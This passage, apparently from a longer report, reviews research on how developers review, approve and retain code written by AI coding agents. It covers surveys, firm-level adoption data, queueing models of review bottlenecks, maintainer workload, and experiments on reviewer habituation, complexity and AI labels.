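Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, October 2026). Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. For AI-authored changes, 61.1% said they require more evidence than for changes by people, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less.

| Answer | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
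|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often suffices for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer's own reasoning through critical cases is what most often suffices | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

For complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect tests when the code is AI-authored, compared with 52.1% when it is human-authored. The share who rewrite part of the logic themselves was also higher for AI-authored code, at 20.5% compared with 11.1%. Respondents were less willing to treat passing tests as sufficient for AI-authored code. Many said missing knowledge of the project makes AI-authored changes harder to approve, and others pointed to plausible code with hidden errors or to the lack of an author who could explain it.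 In the shipping example, a reviewer who works through an order for three shirts will find an error that the agent's own test misses.

Stricter review improves the accepted code only if it reduces acceptance of incorrect changes by a larger proportion than acceptance of correct ones. Suppose the developer in the one-third example becomes stricter, accepting 70% of correct attempts instead of 90% and 10% of incorrect ones instead of 20%. The share of accepted changes that are correct rises from 69% to 78%, but the developer now needs an average of 3.3 attempts before accepting one, up from 2.3.

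A second survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026), analysed answers from 203 developers about how they check the output of agents they use. The most common check was comparing the result with the requirements (63%), followed by inspecting the diff (56%) and trying to understand the approach behind it (53%). Fewer relied on automated tests or continuous integration (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). These priorities match respondents' reasons for stepping in while an agent was working: 65% did so because it had misunderstood the task, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Respondents also restarted sessions, and 37% often abandoned ones that had become too long or confused.

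Reviewing the code does not cover everything an agent does, because a command can delete data without the deletion showing up in the diff. Among respondents who said they carefully read most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often let some kind of action through without examining it closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant.

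Both surveys record what people say they do. Respondents volunteered, and they may describe the review they consider proper rather than the review they actually do. The caution they report does not always appear in direct tests. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a code revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted it. Neither survey follows reviewers over time, so they cannot show whether approval rates change with experience.

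### How much accepted code remains

Acceptance is often partial, because developers keep editing code after accepting it. Sabouri and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* that developers kept 52% of the original suggestions from AI code assistants. That figure covers suggestions made while a person is programming, so it doesn't carry over directly to whole changes written by agents.

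*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions with agents, measures retention in two ways. The code survival rate is the share of the agent's final lines that the developer commits unchanged. Coding efficiency divides the same surviving lines by everything the agent wrote, including lines it later replaced itself. A retention figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which total it uses. For example, if an agent writes 200 lines in total but replaces 80 of them during the session, and the developer commits 90 of the remaining 120 unchanged, the survival rate is 75% and coding efficiency is 45%.

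Once merged, agents' code seems to last at least as long as people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports a hazard ratio of 0.83 when each pull request counts once and code is compared only within the same repository. So among lines of the same age that were still unchanged, those written by agents were modified at a rate about 17% lower than those written by people.

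These results depend on what researchers count. Many human pull requests add vendored code, which is outside libraries copied into the project. It made up 34.1% of human lines and under 4% of agent lines, and including it raised the share of human lines later modified from 30.1% to 50.3%. The researchers' keyword search for "auth", meant to find security-related edits, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which made agent code appear to receive far more preventive maintenance than it did.

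Earlier findings on how long agents' code survives are mixed. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites one study in which human commits survived in full slightly more often than agents' commits, and another in which agents' code lasted about as long as people's but needed more corrective changes. Survival is also weak evidence of correctness, because code that nobody runs can remain unchanged for years, while developers may soon have to change a good function because, for example, a shop has new shipping rules.

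### Keeping the findings and discarding the code

An attempt can be useful even if none of its code is kept. Developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) described letting an AI system explore freely when little would be lost if it failed, then reviewing what it had found and how. Some also built disposable prototypes to try out ideas before committing to one. The paper also describes the risk of mistaking a working prototype for a finished design. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes developers who similarly have the AI write an implementation to get started in the codebase, then rework the architecture.

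Whether to keep a diagnosis, a test or a design depends on whether the developer can check it separately from the code:

- A diagnosis is worth keeping if the developer can confirm it, for example by finding the line that rounds refunds down or by reproducing the double charge on a test card.
- A test is worth keeping if its expected values come from the requirement. A test that expects three €20 shirts to cost €5 to ship would carry the old mistake into the next attempt.
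- A design is worth keeping if the idea suits the project but the agent carried it out badly, as when one shared rounding function is the right plan and the agent has put it in the wrong module.

The earlier formula for restarting gives a rough limit on how long this checking should take. With the same figures, a correct result takes 75 minutes on average. If a confirmed diagnosis doubles the success rate, the average falls to about 38 minutes, so extracting and checking the diagnosis saves time if it takes less than about 37 minutes. Patel and colleagues' experiment with repair plans from a stronger model suggests that such gains are possible.

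*Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) proposes making this separation routine. An agent would explore a problem locally and submit what it had learned, which the project would review before spending time on any implementation. In the online shop, the agent might report that refunds follow a different rounding rule, name the file that contains it and include a test. A maintainer could confirm or correct those claims without reading a three-file refactoring, and the next agent would start with the rule in its request.

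## The cost of reviewing

The programmer Armin Ronacher points out in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it. People who did both rarely produced more than their colleagues could read. With an agent, a developer can get several hundred lines of code from a one-sentence prompt, but the colleague who has to review them reads no faster than before. A change's review burden is the time and attention it requires from people other than its producer. Reviewers' time is limited, so a team that writes code 30% faster will not usually finish 30% more software.

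### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose a team can review 20 changes a day and receives 15. Changes don't arrive evenly, and some take longer to review than others, so a queue forms on busy days and shrinks on quiet ones. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average time from submission to the end of review is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

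where μ is the number of changes the team can review per day and λ is the number that arrive. Here W is 1/(20 − 15), or 0.2 days. If arrivals rise by 30%, to 19.5 a day, W becomes 1/0.5, or 2 days. The team receives 30% more changes, and each one takes ten times as long on average.

| Changes arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time from submission to end of review |
|---|---|---|
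| 15 | 75% | 0.2 days |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 days |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 days |
| 19.9 | 99.5% | 10 days |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

This simplified model treats the team as a single reviewer who takes changes from one queue and works at a constant pace. Real reviewers can shorten the queue by skimming, working late or putting off their own coding, but a change may also have to wait for the one person who knows that part of the program, which lengthens it. The pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Delay grows slowly while the team has time to spare and steeply as that time runs out. Harder reviews add delay just as extra arrivals do. If each review takes 30% longer, capacity falls to about 15.4 changes a day, and the original 15 changes a day take 2.6 days each.

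Delay alone does not reduce output. A team that receives 19.5 changes a day and can review 20 still finishes 19.5 a day, though each change takes longer. Output falls behind when the team needs more reviews than it can do, and rework makes this happen sooner because it adds reviews. *Queue & AI* (2026) is about workflows like this, in which human attention is scarce and some tasks have to be redone.

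Suppose reviewers send back one change in five, and each revised version rejoins the queue. Fifteen new changes a day then require 18.75 reviews, and the average change takes a full day to pass review. At 19.5 new changes a day, the team would need about 24 reviews but can do only 20, of which 16 end in approval. It is producing 30% more changes than before but finishing only about 7% more, and the backlog keeps growing.

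Economists describe the same limit with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production, which is low. In the textbook formula with that elasticity and, for illustration, equal weights,

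output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the work done with AI and H is the human work, both starting at 1. Raising C by 30% raises output by 11%, and doubling it raises output by 21%. However large C becomes, output cannot rise by more than 26% unless H rises too. The limit would loosen if AI took over some of the human steps, which researchers expect as the systems improve, according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

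### Firms before and after they adopted agents

The largest measurement of these effects comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a working paper by two Harvard economists. It uses records from an analytics platform that tracks its customers' code changes, tasks and calendars. The August version covers 300 million events at 718 firms up to March 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the figures from the November version, which covers 445 million events at 655 firms up to August 2026.

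Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at firms that adopt agents at different times. Simply comparing firms that use agents with firms that don't would be misleading, because growing firms may both write more code and buy new tools sooner. Suppose one firm adopts agents in spring and goes from 100 pull requests a month to 140, while another, which will not adopt until autumn, goes from 100 to 110 over the same months. The second firm's increase of 10 is an estimate of how much the first would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect of agents is 30 extra pull requests a month.

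This works only if the early adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way as the others. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying such tools involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, and the time these take has little to do with a firm's growth. The assumption would fail if many firms bought agents just as they were starting a large project, because some of the extra code would have been written anyway.

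| Change after a firm adopted agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Tasks completed | No significant change, with gains above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The last row counts issues in Jira, a program for tracking work. An issue normally covers code that the firm has put into use, so it is closer to finished software than a pull request is. In August, Chen and Stratton could not distinguish the gain from zero, but by November their estimate was slightly above the August limit. A small gain now looks more likely than none, but the estimated gain is only about a third as large as the increase in code.

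In the November data, pull requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews take 58.5% longer, and reviewers leave 38.6% more comments per change. The size of pull requests explains little of this, because if lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request grew by only about 6%. In August, Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision, which suggests that reviewers had more to object to.

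Firms responded by moving effort from writing to reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7% and the review time for each by 58.5%, which would have more than doubled review labour if reviewers had spent all of that time reading. Much of the added time was therefore probably spent waiting between a comment and a reply.

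Chen and Stratton estimate separately how adopting agents affected code, review and output, and connect the three with an economic model. They don't test how faster review would have changed output, so their study doesn't establish whether slow review causes the gap between code and output. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, offered other explanations when the first version came out. Developers may have spent the saved time on testing or old problems, firms may have used AI mainly on low-risk work, and the benefits may take longer to appear.

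In August, Chen and Stratton checked two other possible explanations. Issues might have become larger, so that the same number meant more work, but they found no sign of this when they predicted how long each issue would take an engineer. Firms might also have produced the same output with fewer people. The estimates rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, but those for engineers are less precise and allow a fall of up to 13.8%. Review remains the best-supported explanation because delays, revisions and comments all increased together.

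Other evidence also suggests that the bottleneck comes after coding. In a June 2026 talk reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said that writing code and tests rarely slows the team any more, and that verification, review and security have become the bottlenecks. CircleCI, which sells continuous integration, analysed more than 22 million workflows from August 2026. Its newsletter article *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that activity on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, had risen by 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering any faster. Builds were failing less often than at the start of the year, so broken code seems a less likely cause of the backlog than it was then.

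Released software also needs users, and faster review would not attract them. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

### What reviewers at one company report

Pull request records show how long a review took but not what made it hard. To learn about that from reviewers, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The developers worked at one multinational software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. Respondents who had worked at the company or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding compared their reviews from that time with their current ones. The remaining respondents in each row below saw no change.

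| Experience in code review | Harder or more often than before | Easier or less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the number of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| The change is too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author cannot explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer spends extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| The code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| There is too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
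| The code ignores the project's conventions | 33% | 34% |
| The same mistakes appear in several pull requests | 24% | 32% |
| The author's revision does not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacks needed context | 20% | 47% |

Some results are positive. Descriptions have improved, authors' revisions address comments more reliably, and repeated mistakes have become less common. There was no significant change in how often code breaks conventions or lacks evidence of testing. Of the respondents who had used AI in reviewing, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up.

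In the table, descriptions lack context less often, yet reviewers more often spend extra time on poorly explained changes. A likely reason is that a model can describe in fluent detail what the code does, while the reviewer wants to know why the author chose it and whether a strange line is deliberate. If the author never read the code, the reviewer can't learn this from the description or the author. One interviewee often asked authors whether they had meant to include some addition, and they often said no.

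An interviewee described subtly incorrect code that an agent wrote for a mail product. The change fixed the reported problem and passed review, but it broke the way people view their mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

These figures may be biased, because only about 9% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers, and those with the most trouble may have been keener to reply. Each comparison in the table, except the one about keeping up, went to about 240 to 320 people, far fewer than the headline total. The comparisons also depend on respondents' memories, and the results might differ at another company. Newman and colleagues chose most of their interviewees from the busiest reviewers, which probably explains why those developers complained more about repeated mistakes than the survey respondents did.

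The survey and the Harvard data agree that review has become slower or harder, but they agree less about the size of changes. Sixty percent of respondents see oversized changes more often, while the firm-level estimates imply that pull requests are only slightly larger on average. Both can be true if a minority of changes have become very large, since reviewers would remember those. Jellyfish's own earlier research falls in between: it found that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code.

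### Who saves time and who spends it

A developer who delegates a task to an agent benefits immediately, but someone else does part of the resulting work. In the earlier example with a success rate of 0.8, using the agent took the developer 39 minutes on average, including later repairs, compared with 60 minutes by hand. Suppose a colleague needs 20 minutes more to review the agent's change than to review one that the developer wrote and can explain. The team then saves only 1 minute, while the developer saves 21. If two reviewers each need the extra 20 minutes, the team loses 19 minutes, but the developer has the same reason to delegate.

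Reviewers spend the extra minutes working out what the code was meant to do. Suppose a reviewer in the online shop finds that the new rounding function treats refunds like purchases. A colleague who wrote the function by hand can say whether they considered refunds, but if an agent wrote it and nobody read it, the reviewer has to look up the refund rule, search for other code that depends on it and work out what the request was supposed to achieve. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

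Reviewers used to read a change more quickly if its author was experienced and had a good record. One interviewee explained that this no longer works when nobody knows how much of the change the author examined, so reviewers have to read every pull request as carefully as they once read an intern's.

Feedback can be wasted in the same way. One interviewee described trying to coach an agent through review comments, which the developer merely passed on, until it became clear that the agent couldn't do the job. The reviewer had in effect taken over the repair work that the developer had skipped, but communicated with the agent more slowly and had no control over its prompts.

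Each submission also delays other people's. In the queueing model, a small lasting increase in arrivals adds a total of μ/(μ − λ)² days of delay across the queue for each extra change. At 15 arrivals a day, this is 0.8 days, including the 0.2 days the extra change itself takes. At 19.5 arrivals a day, the total is 80 days, but the developer who submits the extra change notices only the 2 days it takes, because the other 78 are delays to colleagues' changes.

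Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, that product managers used to prune requests before anyone wrote code because engineers' time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, he said, review is the only filter left. CodeRabbit sells review software and sponsored the LeadDev survey Kerner reports, in which 45% of 377 engineers and managers called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivery. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 44% said code authors now discuss designs with them less in advance and 20% disagreed, which gives some support to Gill's account. A reviewer who first sees a design in the finished code must either accept it or ask for much of the work to be redone.

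*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines reviewability debt as the reasons, checks and ownership that a contributor left out and a reviewer must supply. The paper distinguishes reviewability from correctness, since a correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains or tests it. It can also be easy to review an incomplete change if its author states its purpose and says which parts are uncertain. In the rounding example, the contributor would save the reviewer more time by writing "I have not checked how refunds work" than by adding another page describing the new function.

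An October 2026 paper uses answers from 239 practitioners in 31 countries, as many respondents as in the work on approval discussed earlier, so the two are probably not independent. Respondents did not reject changes just because an AI system had written them. They looked for a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, checks beyond continuous integration, a contributor who answers questions and someone who will be responsible for the code after the merge. When these were missing, they described postponing the change, passing it to someone else or reviewing it more as an auditor would than as a colleague would. Some of these answers concern hypothetical scenarios, not reviews they had done.

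### Volunteer maintainers

A company saves time on coding and also does the reviewing, so it can move people from one job to the other, as the firms in Chen and Stratton's data did. An open-source project usually can't, because volunteers do the reviewing while someone outside the project saves the coding time or gains a public contribution to show an employer. In February 2026, Ronacher counted more than 2,500 open pull requests on one project, OpenClaw. If its maintainers handled ten a day, clearing them would take over eight months, even with no new submissions.

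Many contributors never return. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. Maintainers have traditionally helped newcomers partly because a newcomer might learn the project and become a regular contributor. A contributor who just passes the maintainer's comments to an agent doesn't learn from them.

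Maintainers have begun to protect their time. Afroz and colleagues, also cited in the triage paper, followed 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. The fall could be due to weaker submissions or stricter maintainers, and the estimate does not separate the two. Either way, some honest newcomers will probably face more suspicion. In older research by Steinmacher and colleagues, about 30% of people with unaccepted pull requests said the experience had discouraged them.

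Maintainers can use written rules to be strict without guessing who used an agent. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Maintainers' reasons for writing such rules included scarce attention, legal risk and the wish to keep a path open for beginners. Requiring contributors to understand and answer for their code shifts some of the work back to those who saved time by using an agent. But this requirement is hard to enforce, because a maintainer may need several exchanges to discover that a contributor doesn't understand the change.

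The triage paper's respondents paid attention to whether a newcomer answered questions and revised the work during the current review, which is a fairer test than GitHub history. A first-time contributor who used an agent heavily but can explain the refund rule would pass, while an established contributor who forwards machine-written replies might not. Applying the test still takes the maintainer's attention, which is why some respondents also wanted to limit how many generated changes could enter the queue.

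### Review as a way to understand the program

Some of the added review effort may be worthwhile. Woodruff argues that a review bottleneck is a safeguard when more changes arrive and their quality is lower, because reviewers catch the faults and send the work back. On this account, much of the gap between extra code and extra output consists of changes that should not have been finished. The November data give this some support, because bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents.

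Woodruff had previously written that most teams handle the large volume of changes by approving them without reading them, but he withdrew that claim after seeing the data. He still has two reservations. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and bug reports are weak evidence about serious outages, which the paper doesn't measure. Individuals could also be reviewing less carefully even if the averages are steady. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 47% said they fall short of the thoroughness they want more often than before, while 19% said less often.

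Besides catching faults, review has always spread knowledge of each part of the program beyond its author and given experienced developers a chance to teach. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Hiring more reviewers therefore helps only after they have learned the system, and they learn it partly by reviewing. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had built an agent to help with reviews but hesitated to let it run alone, because review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

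The reviewer's understanding of the code becomes more important when agents write it. A developer who writes a function by hand understands it before anyone reviews it. If the developer only delegated the task, the reviewer may be the first person to understand the function, and sometimes the only one. If the reviewer doesn't spend time understanding it, someone else on the team will have to do so later, when changing the function or repairing it during an outage.

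But the same survey suggests that reviewers are getting less of this benefit for their time. Sixty-two percent said review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. Half found it less useful for learning new ways to write code. Forty-three percent found it less useful for understanding the codebase, while 38% disagreed. Reviewing also left 56% feeling more drained than before. However, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, where a person's knowledge of the project matters most.

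Nobody learns anything while a change waits for review. In the queueing example with 19.5 arrivals a day, each change takes two days from submission to the end of review, but the review itself takes only a twentieth of a day. A team could remove most of that delay by submitting fewer changes or making more time for reviewing, without shortening any review.

The prospect of a large gain in output can lead managers to rush reviews. In a projection from Chen and Stratton's model, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Five-year projections from a model of such a fast-changing technology deserve little confidence. Woodruff points out that smaller changes, better tests and clearer diffs would shorten the time to approval. A target would also shorten it if people met the target by approving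 changes they had not understood, and managers could not tell the difference from a dashboard.

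## Why people approve code they should not

Reviewers may approve wrong code because they trust the agent, have too little time, have stopped paying attention after many similar reviews, or can't follow a complicated change. Some writers add that coding agents reward users unpredictably, as slot machines do, which makes developers too ready to see a result as a success. Several of these causes can operate together, but each leads to different predictions.

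| Explanation | Why the person approves | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rational trust | The agent's record suggests that closer reading isn't worth the time | Scrutiny falls where the record is good and rises after failures |
| Workload | There is no time to read everything | Busy reviewers become easier on all changes, whoever wrote them |
| Habituation | Approving has become routine | Scrutiny falls with repetition, even if the code gets no better |
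| Complexity | Checking is hard and a finished answer is at hand | Errors pass more often in complicated code, even the first time a reviewer sees it |
| Intermittent reward | A plausible result feels like the win the developer was hoping for | Developers keep prompting, and keep accepting results, after it has stopped saving time |

### When trusting the agent is reasonable

Reading less carefully can be the right decision. Suppose a careful reading takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of incorrect changes, and each incorrect change that is approved takes two hours to repair later. If 30% of an agent's changes are incorrect, careful reading takes an average of 27 minutes per change, including repairs, and approving everything unread takes 36. If a better agent gets only 10% wrong, careful reading takes 22 minutes and approving everything unread takes 12.

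A reviewer who stops reading when the better agent arrives therefore saves time. But 10% of that agent's changes are incorrect and all the incorrect ones get accepted, whereas careful reading of the worse agent's work let through only 6%. A rise in wrong acceptances doesn't by itself show that reviewers have become careless, because not reading can be a sensible response to better code, provided that later repairs take as little work as the reviewer assumes.

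That reasoning requires an accurate view of the agent's record, which reviewers seldom have. They know about the errors they catch, but the ones they miss may surface months later in someone else's work. With the worse agent, a careful reviewer of 100 changes approves 76, of which 70 are correct. If the reviewer hears about only two of the six mistakes, 97% of the approvals appear to be correct, when only 92% are.

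Trust in colleagues is also a poor model for trust in agents. The undated essay *Some thoughts on LLM coding* points out that reviewers normally relax once a colleague has shown that they get details right, and that a colleague learns from corrections. A developer has to repeat a correction to an agent in each new session, through instruction files that the agent may not follow. The essay describes models that repeatedly failed to follow an instruction about which command to use for installing packages. On this view, a reviewer has less reason to relax after ten good changes from an agent than after ten from a person, particularly if the eleventh is a different kind of task.

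Knowing about past failures doesn't seem to restore people's caution, though it should if their trust is rational. Wu and colleagues asked agent users whether they knew of any security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after they accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These answers are about actions such as running commands, not diffs. Also, people who approve more freely may run into more incidents.

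Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. This suggests that people can be overconfident about code they write with AI help. The experiment doesn't measure how people now review a finished change, because participants were writing code, and their assistant was much weaker than today's agents.

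### Reviewers who approve more over time

Habituation is hard to study because it requires following the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) did this using AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. The study compared the earlier and later reviews of the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Together they had written 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

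| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share that approved the change, first and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Share that approved the change, first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Share that requested changes, first and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from submission to review, first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

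Most of the other reviews contained only comments, which is why the approval rates are far below the merge rates reported earlier. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

In the same projects, reviewers' approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The January rate was higher than the 30.7% for agents, but the June rate was about ten points lower than the agents' rate. These figures cover the reviewers as a group, because too few had enough reviews of both kinds in both periods to compare them individually. The fall still makes a general decline in standards unlikely, since lower standards should have raised approval of people's pull requests too.

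Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because comments per review fell by 22% as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. The researchers argue that if reviewers had merely come to trust the agents, they would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as before.

However, the number of comments is a weak measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code. A reviewer who reads every line of a good change may find nothing to say, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not measure whether the code was correct, and developers updated all four main agents during 2025.

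The acceptance formula shows how much this gap matters. Treat each review as a single decision and suppose, for illustration, that reviewers accept 90% of correct changes and 20% of incorrect ones. An approval rate of 30.1% then means that 14% of the changes were correct. Two quite different developments could raise the approval rate to 36.8%:

| What changed | Correct changes submitted | Incorrect changes that reviewers accept | Approved changes that are correct |
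|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14% | 20% | 43% |
| Only the code improved | 24% | 20% | 59% |
| Only the reviewers became laxer | 14% | 28% | 35% |

Approval rates alone cannot distinguish a team whose merged code is getting better from one whose merged code is getting worse.

Yu and colleagues tried in several ways to rule out the possibility that approval rose because the agents improved. The median size of the pull requests stayed flat, but changes of the same size can differ greatly in quality. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin. This could be because the reviewers changed, or because all three products improved that year.

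They also fitted a model for each reviewer that predicted approval from experience (the number of previous reviews) and the date. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers and the date for 46%, which suggests that experience matters more. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and a median of 17 reviews per person provides little information for separating the two effects.

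Reviewers may also have learned what to ask for. Maintainers assign issues to Copilot themselves, so an experienced one can choose tasks it handles well and describe them more fully. The share of correct changes would then rise with the reviewer's experience, even if the agent never changed and the reviewer stayed just as strict. Copilot had the largest rise in approval of the four agents, at 9.1 percentage points, though it also had by far the most reviewers. The rises for Devin and Codex were small enough to be due to chance, and the estimate for Cursor was slightly negative.

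Researchers would need to know which changes were wrong to distinguish habituation from justified trust. A team could submit changes with known faults at intervals and record how many its reviewers catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 28% in the share of faulty changes that reviewers accept, the team would need to plant about 440 in each period, which is more than most teams could manage.

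### Too much to read

The longer waits described in the previous section are a sign that many reviewers have more work than they can handle. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that reading line by line cannot keep up with the code agents produce, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Respondents who found some parts of supervising agents more demanding were also more likely to approve code they did not fully understand. This is an association at one point in time, and people may find supervision harder because they understand less of the code.

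Workload alone doesn't explain Yu and colleagues' results well. Overloaded reviewers might also approve human-written changes without careful review, but approval of those fell. The typical wait more than tripled, but reviews that took longer were not significantly more likely to end in approval. The wait is also a poor measure of how long the reviewer spent reading, since a pull request may sit untouched overnight.

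An overloaded reviewer can also postpone a difficult change or pass it to a colleague. Workload may matter most in combination with another cause. For example, a reviewer with ten minutes left might skim the agent's changes because its last 20 caused no trouble, but read a new colleague's properly. None of these studies deliberately varied reviewers' workload, so the size of its effect is unknown.

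### Complicated code, with and without an AI label

The experiment with 385 developers mentioned earlier gives the clearest evidence of a cause, because the researchers controlled both the code and its correctness. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), each participant reviewed a set of changes that included one code revision, a small edit proposed in response to a reviewer's comment. On GitHub, a developer can accept such an edit with one click.

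Some participants saw simple code and others complex code. The researchers labelled each revision as written by a person or by an AI system, and made some revisions correct and others incorrect. This let them count over-compliance (accepting an incorrect revision) separately from under-compliance (rejecting a correct one).

Greater complexity significantly increased over-compliance. The study found no statistical support for an effect of the label on decisions, or for a difference in the effect of complexity between the two labels. Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to make people rely on mental shortcuts and on whatever suggestion was already available, and the result is consistent with that.

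This happened in a single session, so people can accept wrong code without being worn down by months of reviewing. It also suggests that agents may increase wrong acceptances even if nobody trusts them more than a colleague, because they can produce large, intricate changes with little effort, the kind in which reviewers miss errors. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. But the experiment used revisions to one snippet, which are much smaller than a typical agent's pull request, and it doesn't show how the effect grows with size.

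A second experiment also found that an AI label had no effect, but that the author's job title did. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, November 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed help from AI and whether the author appeared as a Level 1 engineer, the most junior title, or as a principal engineer.

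The AI disclosure made no detectable difference to how participants rated the code or its author. Ratings of the author's competence were an estimated 0.03 standard deviations lower with the disclosure, and the confidence interval excluded a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported. Participants rated identical code 0.15 standard deviations higher when its author had the senior title, and rated the author's competence 0.18 standard deviations higher. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 moves an average piece of code from the 50th to about the 56th percentile.

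The study did not measure whether a senior title led anyone to accept a bug, and a rating is not the same as an approval. The title had no effect on how many comments participants left. Some participants may also have overlooked the AI disclosure, which was one sentence in the commit message. At least some noticed it, since 28 of the 238 written responses to code with the disclosure mentioned AI, compared with 7 of the 236 responses to code without it.

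The seniority effect matters for agents because developers often submit agents' code under their own names. If a principal engineer submits an agent's change without reading it, colleagues may trust it more because of expertise that played no part in it. The engineer's job title would then be misleading even if they disclosed using AI.

Studies of AI labels have produced mixed results. Rahman and colleagues cite an older experiment in which 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often, and another in which 28 participants checked code more thoroughly when told a language model had written it. Familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference between studies. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers who had not adopted AI rated its users as less competent, while those who had adopted it did not. At Microsoft,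 97.8% of participants used AI to write code.

People also describe stricter standards than they apply in these experiments. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a revision that had passed continuous integration. For refactoring, 146 were less willing when AI had generated the revision and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. Years of review experience made no detectable difference. The wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated the gap, but the answers leaned toward distrust of AI-generated revisions. A reviewer can distrust AI-written code in general and still approve a change after failing to find the error in it.

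### The gambling argument

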